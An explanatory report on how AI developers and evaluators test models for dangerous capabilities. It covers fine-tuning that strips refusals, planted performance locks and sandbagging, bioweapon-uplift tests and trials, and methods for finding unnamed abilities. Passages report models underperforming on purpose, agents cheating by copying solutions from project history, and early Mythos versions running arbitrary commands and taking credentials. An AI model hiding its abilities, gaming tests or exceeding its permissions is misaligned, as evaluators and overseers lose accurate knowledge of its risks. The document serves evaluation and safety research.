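The training improved the model's biology results considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, though on most tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

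The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it never succeeded without hints in any of five simulated networks. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

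According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the weights.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, but it has gaps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They had some reason to think this would not help much, because o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology data, did no better on the biology tests. The comparison with o3 is also only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3, which rested partly on tests.

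The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

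### Are planted locks too easy to undo?

The main objection to these experiments is that the concealment they test may be unusually easy to undo. The researchers installed the locks themselves, usually by lightly fine-tuning a model that already had the skill, and a little more fine-tuning removed them. Greenblatt and colleagues add that, before locking most of their models, they had specially trained them to do the tasks well, so the skill may have been easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own results.

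Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection on tiny models that had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task before they were locked, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, but the number was still small. This result is only modest reassurance because it comes from a toy task.

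Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues more generally that if underperforming worsens a model's training score, training should tend to remove the underperformance, whatever caused it. This should not take many examples, because "stop underperforming" is a simple change, and a few examples are enough to remove refusals. If this is right, it matters less exactly how researchers plant a lock, and success with several kinds of lock would be fairly strong evidence. Le and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance from models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning and had no password. However, their failure with circuit-breaking shows that a method that works on one kind of lock may not work on another.

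The reply also depends on two conditions that may not hold. The examples have to be at least as good as the best the model can do, and the model has to underperform during training as well as in the test. Redwood Research describes a developer who has only ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training does not correct the underperformance.

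A harder problem to get around is that researchers can only hide an ability they already know how to bring out, since otherwise they could not check whether they had recovered it. So no experiment of this kind can show that fine-tuning would find an ability that nobody has ever brought out.

Natural ignorance is a separate problem, because fine-tuning can also teach. If a model improves after training, the tester needs to know whether the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it learns from that example, subtract the average loss that the finished model has on new examples, and add up the differences:

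EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss).

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose a model can only guess at yes-or-no questions, so its loss is one bit per question. If it starts answering perfectly after 10 examples, it has absorbed about 10 bits. If it needs 10,000 examples, it has absorbed about 10,000 bits and was probably learning something new.

*Bits That Count* reports that, across several families of models and kinds of task, drawing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result from experiments that limited how many parameters training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement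 from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

By this standard, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues seem to lack the knowledge. They withstood extensive training on the missing biology, whereas one demonstration was enough to unlock many of the locked models. So how easily a lock opens is very little guide to how easily an attacker could teach a model something it never learned. If an unfamiliar model improves quickly with training, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. Slow improvement is weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because an ability hidden well enough to resist training would produce the same result.

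### Why test scores are lower bounds

If a model carries out an attack in a test, that proves it has the ability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with one combination of model, prompt, tools, training and budget. Suppose the developer of the bank's chatbot runs 300 independent attempts at a break-in and all of them fail. By the usual statistical rule, the chance of success is probably below 1% per attempt. Another thousand failures would lower that figure, but it would still apply only to attempts made in the same way, and a better prompt or a good demonstration could change the result completely.

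This is why researchers read test scores as lower bounds on ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. Changing the model's weights or activations, as in fine-tuning and steering, makes for a stricter test, though it covers only the changes that someone has tried. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) finds that the success of some such attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks, so these attacks can be informative even about a model whose weights will never be public.

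A developer can still argue for a limit on what particular people could do with a model. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors who try to get dangerous help from it. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for, and each is probably more skilled, so if they fail, the terrorists are likely to fail too. This argument holds only while the model and the available techniques stay the same. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as techniques improve and restrict the model if the contractors start to succeed. With open weights, the testers would have to stand in for everyone who might ever work on the model, including people using methods not yet invented, and the developer can't take the weights back.

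*Frontier Lag* (2026) observes that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those abilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. The chatbot's developer would then report that the model failed 300 times with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget, and say whether anyone had tried fine-tuning it, instead of reporting that the model cannot break into a network.

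## Tests for named dangers before release

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including "cyber-offense", but described each only briefly. To turn the list into tests, evaluators still had to work out what a model should attempt, with what help, and how well it would have to do before anyone should worry. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company did this for chemical and biological weapons.

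### From a danger to a score

Testers begin by describing how a model could lead to harm, including who might use it, what they would do with it and how much damage could follow. Anthropic considers two scenarios. In the first, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. In the second, it helps a better-resourced team with expert backing to develop a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

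The wording of a threshold affects which models reach it. Anthropic conceded that "significant help" to such a team, read literally, would cover Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make people more productive in general. By September 2026, when it released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed its definition of the new-weapons danger. A model now reaches that threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

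Testers next need to find the bottlenecks, the steps where most people would get stuck. A model's failure at an unavoidable step is reassuring, at least about users who couldn't do that step themselves, but success shows only that one obstacle is gone. Anthropic therefore treats success on one of its tests, which involves designing biological sequences, as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model could design new ones.

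Testers can't ask a model to build a weapon, so they write tasks that stand in for the hardest steps. Anthropic's tasks include virology questions with images, long planning exercises that the model carries out with software tools, and laboratory protocols that people write with the model's help. Some tasks turn out to be poor substitutes. One test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on their orders. In September Anthropic said it intended to retire this test because the automatic grader might reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones.

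Testers then have to keep refusals from hiding what a model can do. Anthropic ran its automated tests on a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and on several snapshots, which are copies saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score on each test. The highest of several noisy scores will usually be a little too high, but it is better to err in that direction when estimating the most a model can do. Tests with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It inferred from the automated tests that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model.

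Even a helpful-only model may refuse some tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally did so on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, but the company believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

The model also needs tools, and enough time and tokens to use them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied web search, research tools and, for some tasks, specialised software. Its staff studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to deal with them. In one test, the model had to predict how RNA sequences behave and design better ones. It had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and it made eight attempts. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the data and had never published them, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

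Anthropic needed a human comparison to interpret the scores. Dyno had already given the RNA task to 57 people skilled in both machine learning and biology, and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Similar time limits make the comparison between the model and the experts fair, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them and could pay for many more attempts.

Finally, the testers choose the score at which they would consider the ability notable. The results for Mythos Preview were mixed.

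| Test | Result that would count as notable | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Average above 75% of the human participants, with a higher mark at the best of them | Above 75% of them, below the best |
| Protocols that biologists wrote with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 possible | 4.3 |
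| Experts' ratings of its help, from 0 to 4 | Known weapons: median of 2. New weapons: a 4 from at least a third of the experts | Median of 2, and no 4s |

Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had crossed the known-weapons threshold, so it applied safeguards in case it had. It concluded that the model had not crossed the new-weapons threshold. The automated tests contributed little to that conclusion, because a test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scored 0.79 and 0.91 on the long virology tasks, and Anthropic had dropped other tests because an older model had scored near the maximum on them. Much of the evidence about new weapons therefore came from people's judgments of the model.

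### Expert ratings

More than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology, immunology and chemical defence worked with Mythos Preview on plans for a catastrophic attack and then rated its help. The exercise was a form of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it supplied rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Two of the biologists gave it a 3.

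The specialists found the model very good at summarising research across several fields. They also found that it preferred complicated approaches to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on users' bad ideas without questioning them. Several thought it was most helpful in the fields a user knew least about. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people don't notice mistakes outside their own field.

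That warning applies to the ratings too, and because the panels are small, the results also depend heavily on whom the company asks. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The decisions are also getting harder. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the new-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

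In September Anthropic also tried a more direct comparison on a defensive problem. Five teams of biologists, each with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Only two of the teams included experts on plant disease. The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-expert team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic had no group working without it to check this against.

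### Trials with human participants

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into those who may use the model and those who may not, give everyone the same task and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 guide to such trials, avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

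In Anthropic's protocol trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write instructions for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than 6 people who had only the internet, but its best protocol still contained two critical errors. In five runs without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists don't seem to have added much.

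Novices can gain a great deal from language models on written and computer-based problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight collections. Ten participants from outside science alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without the models. Participants with access could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

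Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four collections for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user may be able to get more from the same models than these novices did.

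The largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory gave a very different result. For the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so that the groups would start with the same skill.

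For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

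The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers later pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

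This surprised people who had followed the models' progress on written tests. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the control group completing the core tasks.

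One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. But the models had also given bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task, of whom only 12 (21%) finished it. But only 29 of the 56 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 41% of those 29 finished. Many of the others had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, so fewer people had failed at the bench than the original count suggested.

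The 41% may be too high for everyone else, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure evidently happened before hand skills mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, and they expect a new trial could show more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials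 themselves.

Few other trials have had participants do practical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including two other laboratory pilots. In one, with five people in each group, the trend favoured AI, but the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive. The other had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift.

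Larger trials are slow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports one organiser's lessons from the trial of 153 novices. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. This makes sense only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models. Another trial with novices also wouldn't show how much a model helps a team of experts, and trials with experts are harder to design and recruit for.

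In practice, developers run smaller trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, describes a trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and had too few participants for statistical significance. The comparison group used a rival model, Kimi K3, rather than the internet alone. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk one more model adds when Kimi K3 is already available. But it doesn't measure how much more either model helps than the internet alone, and it can miss the gradual build-up across releases that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

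### What a run of failures can rule out

Many of these results are failures by a handful of people or in a handful of runs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, a tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

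*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If none of *n* trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. In Anthropic's second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Counted simply as ten failures, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The model's five runs on the protocol task without a human partner are compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

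A low success rate can still matter if many people try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). A tester who runs 20 attempts therefore has a 36% chance of seeing only failures, and would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Counting only successes discards information, however. In the protocol trial, the best of the 12 protocols written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, and ten had at least four. If the true rate of complete protocols were near the upper limit for 12 failures in 12 attempts, about 22%, we would expect more near misses. This is another reason to grade the steps as well as the final result.

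The formula also assumes independent attempts, but repeated runs with the same prompt often fail for the same reason. Different people bring different ideas, so a trial with 12 participants may cover more approaches than 300 automated runs.

Comparing two groups takes even more people. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the language-model group would finish the core tasks. About 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against one that would double the number of novices who could do the work.

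### Outside evaluators

So far the developer has mostly been testing its own models. Companies also let outsiders test models before release, but often on terms that limit what the outsiders can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators can often only send a model prompts and read its replies, with little information about how the company built or tested it. Evaluators also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

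A week is usually enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but not to write new tests, build a scaffold or repeat runs that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can state plainly what an evaluation involved. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
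| AL1 | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; snapshots; a helpful-only version; safety filters switched off on request | Sensitive subjects in the training data; the system's tools and permissions; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning; the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
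| AL3 | The model's activations and the other internal quantities used in training | A breakdown of the training data; full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most for the problems described so far. Fine-tuning has been the most dependable way to recover hidden abilities in experiments, and an evaluator with AL1 can't use it. AL2 also gives access to token probabilities, which help with rare successes. If a model gives a dangerous short answer one time in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing it, but with AL2 could read its probability directly. Reading probabilities works less well for a long attack, which can succeed in many ways.

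Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to bypass the safeguards, and supervising one takes staff time. A longer evaluation may also delay a release, or cover a different version from the one the company sells. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, and that AL2 is feasible today. They base the levels on public information, so they may underestimate the access some evaluators already have.

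In November 2026, METR assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research (METR, 2026). Its access consisted of ordinary use of Anthropic's programming interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For its broader view, it refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

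### Dangers missing from the list

More access would make test results more reliable, but evaluators would still have to choose what to test for. All the tests described here began with a route to harm that somebody had named. Anthropic concentrates on the chemical and biological attacks with the largest consequences. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it leaves less attention for smaller or more unusual attacks. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that testing a model reveals less about dangers that depend on how it interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. Such dangers are hard to turn into a scored task.

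Tests for a named danger have the same problem, because they are graded against expected solutions. The automatic grader in the DNA test could reject a workable design for being unusual, and unusual designs are the most likely to surprise the testers. In April Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It said it was not confident that it had found every such problem. Even if every existing test works properly, the whole set can miss a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of.

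## Searching for abilities that nobody has named

Testers who don't know which abilities to look for can have a language model invent tests. They can also let people experiment freely with the model being tested, read through what it did on other tasks, or compare it with its predecessor. These methods can reveal unexpected abilities, but it is hard to know how many they miss.

### Having a model invent the tests

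In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) built a system in which a "scientist" model proposes new kinds of task and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can fill both roles.

The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score its answers. It corrects errors in the program and adjusts the difficulty to what the subject can do. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. A program scores the answers to tasks with a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the others. Tasks on which the subject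 consistently succeeds are added to the archive as capabilities, and those on which it consistently fails are added as weaknesses. Both can prompt later proposals. At the end, the scientist writes a report on the most surprising results.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with the reviewers' scores (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were slightly too high and agreed less on very difficult tasks. The lower agreement on difficult tasks matters because a new ability is most likely to appear on tasks that were too hard for earlier models.

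The experiments also covered only single text replies, so they could not have revealed an ability that requires using tools over many steps. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar search for new task families. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a chosen subject into a hierarchy of capabilities, then picks the tests that would be most informative. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but the experiments used a fixed set of capabilities within the subject.

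### The scientist's blind spots

The search can only find abilities that the scientist proposes tasks for. Lu and colleagues' results support this. When they made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many were similar to the tasks GPT-4o had proposed, but others were odd, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. GPT-4o's search had therefore missed many things that GPT-4o could attempt. Repeated searches by GPT-4o had given consistent results, which a developer could easily take to mean that the search was complete.

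Using several scientists helps, but only if their blind spots differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models improve. In one comparison in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but did not remove the blind spot they shared. These studies measured mistakes on fixed questions and claims, so they are only indirect evidence about which tasks a model would propose.

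The objection limits what an uneventful search can show, but a surprising success is informative whoever proposed the task.

People can also check the coverage of their tests against a list that someone else drew up. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15,934 papers on language models into 14 domains of capability and 91 narrower skills. Such a list can expose neglected skills, but its categories are based on human cognitive science, so an ability unlike any human skill might not fit.

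### What people find by experimenting

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small neural network directly, without running any code or training the network. One such network scored about 20 times as many points in the video game Breakout as a network trained in the usual way, although that comparison was probably weak. OpenAI had released Astra to the public in September, more than a month before the report.

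Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in three days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They also asked Astra for networks that could play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that existed nowhere else. These did as well as the networks for the ordinary game, so Astra was not recalling a network from its training data. But the ability was narrower than it first appeared. Astra's networks recognised only about 50% of handwritten digits, while a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit recognised 82%.

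Goworek and colleagues suspect the ability was a side effect of other training, perhaps reinforcement learning on programming. One reason is that outsiders reported it before the developer did. The researchers can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar tasks. Part of the skill had appeared earlier. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could write an ordinary program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. The later models' new skill was translating such a program into weights.

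Developers also experiment before release. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal programming tools for 24 hours while a small group examined it. Security specialists improvised attacks, and the team replayed a week of real programming requests from inside the company. Nobody had written those requests to test for a particular danger, so they could reveal things a planned test would not.

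The review was mainly a check for acute misbehaviour, and Anthropic learned more once its staff began using the model. Early versions ran arbitrary commands through a tool meant only for editing files, and took passwords and other credentials from the memory of running programs. Anthropic had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. It had struggled to make its automated behavioural tests imitate long sessions on networked computers, where such actions occurred.

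*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for long, open-ended tasks in realistic settings because they can give early warning of abilities that standard tests miss. Searching for unknown flaws in real software is one such task. But these tasks are expensive, and someone still has to notice what the model did.

### Reading the transcripts

A score records whether a model completed its task, but the transcript may show an ability that nobody meant to measure. For example, an agent might fail to repair a program but break into the machine that holds the answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that shortcuts can inflate a score and faults in the test environment can lower it.

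Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts for Mythos Preview, and software screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Models can help with the reading, but they may overlook behaviour that nobody has described to them. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a project's history for the solution to a programming task. Opus described the search as routine until the researchers gave it a report that described this way of cheating.

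Hodoscope is software that looks for differences between groups of AI transcripts. It summarises every action in the transcripts and places similar actions close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group, such as the transcripts from one model, has unusually many actions, and a person decides whether those differences matter.

This exposed a previously unknown fault in the programming test Commit0: agents could copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%. In three sets of transcripts, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggestions would have reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than by choosing at random. Zhong and colleagues were looking for cheating, but the same comparison could reveal an unexpected skill. The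 comparison would not work if every group showed the behaviour equally often.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models by giving them the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped those that recurred. The researchers then checked the resulting descriptions on 500 other prompts. The method found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%.

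The method missed an assumption that researchers had planted in another model, that the user was a woman, because the model never expressed it in its replies to those prompts. The method could miss a dangerous ability in the same way, since hardly any ordinary conversation calls for an attack on a computer network.

A broad archive of difficult tasks should be better for finding new abilities. Lu and colleagues ran their 1,330 GPT-4o tasks on a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, without changing the instructions or scoring. A developer could rerun an old archive on each new model and look closely at any task that all earlier models had failed.

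### Looking inside the model

A model's internals can contain information that its answers do not show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 81.9%.

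Probes can also give false alarms. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, on all eight tasks tested, probes could extract the right answer before the model could produce it. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is there, but not that the model can use it. Training a probe requires examples of right and wrong answers, so somebody has to name the ability first.

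Other methods don't need such examples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of two models to find features that only one has. It found features for political slant and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which are propensities, not new abilities.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to read another model's weights without running it. The reader detected backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a secret trigger, although its training had included no examples of them. Its AUC was 0.93 on one kind of attack and 0.81 across a wider range. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and asked which one someone had sabotaged. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the sabotage took place throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it came afterwards, but it never identified the trigger or the behaviour.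 For now, testers may be able to tell from a model's weights that it is suspicious, but not what it can do.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Even a behaviour that testers have named may be too rare to appear in their sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small sample of requests to predict the worst result among a much larger number. Every request has some probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated *p* directly as the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer.

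They converted each *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest requests, the theory of extreme values suggests that the highest score to expect from *n* requests rises in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extended it.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a *p* of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in requests has reduced −log *p* by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a *p* of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

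The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. Because the line depends on only ten points, a few unusual requests can change it a lot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each request and extends the forecasts to unseen requests.

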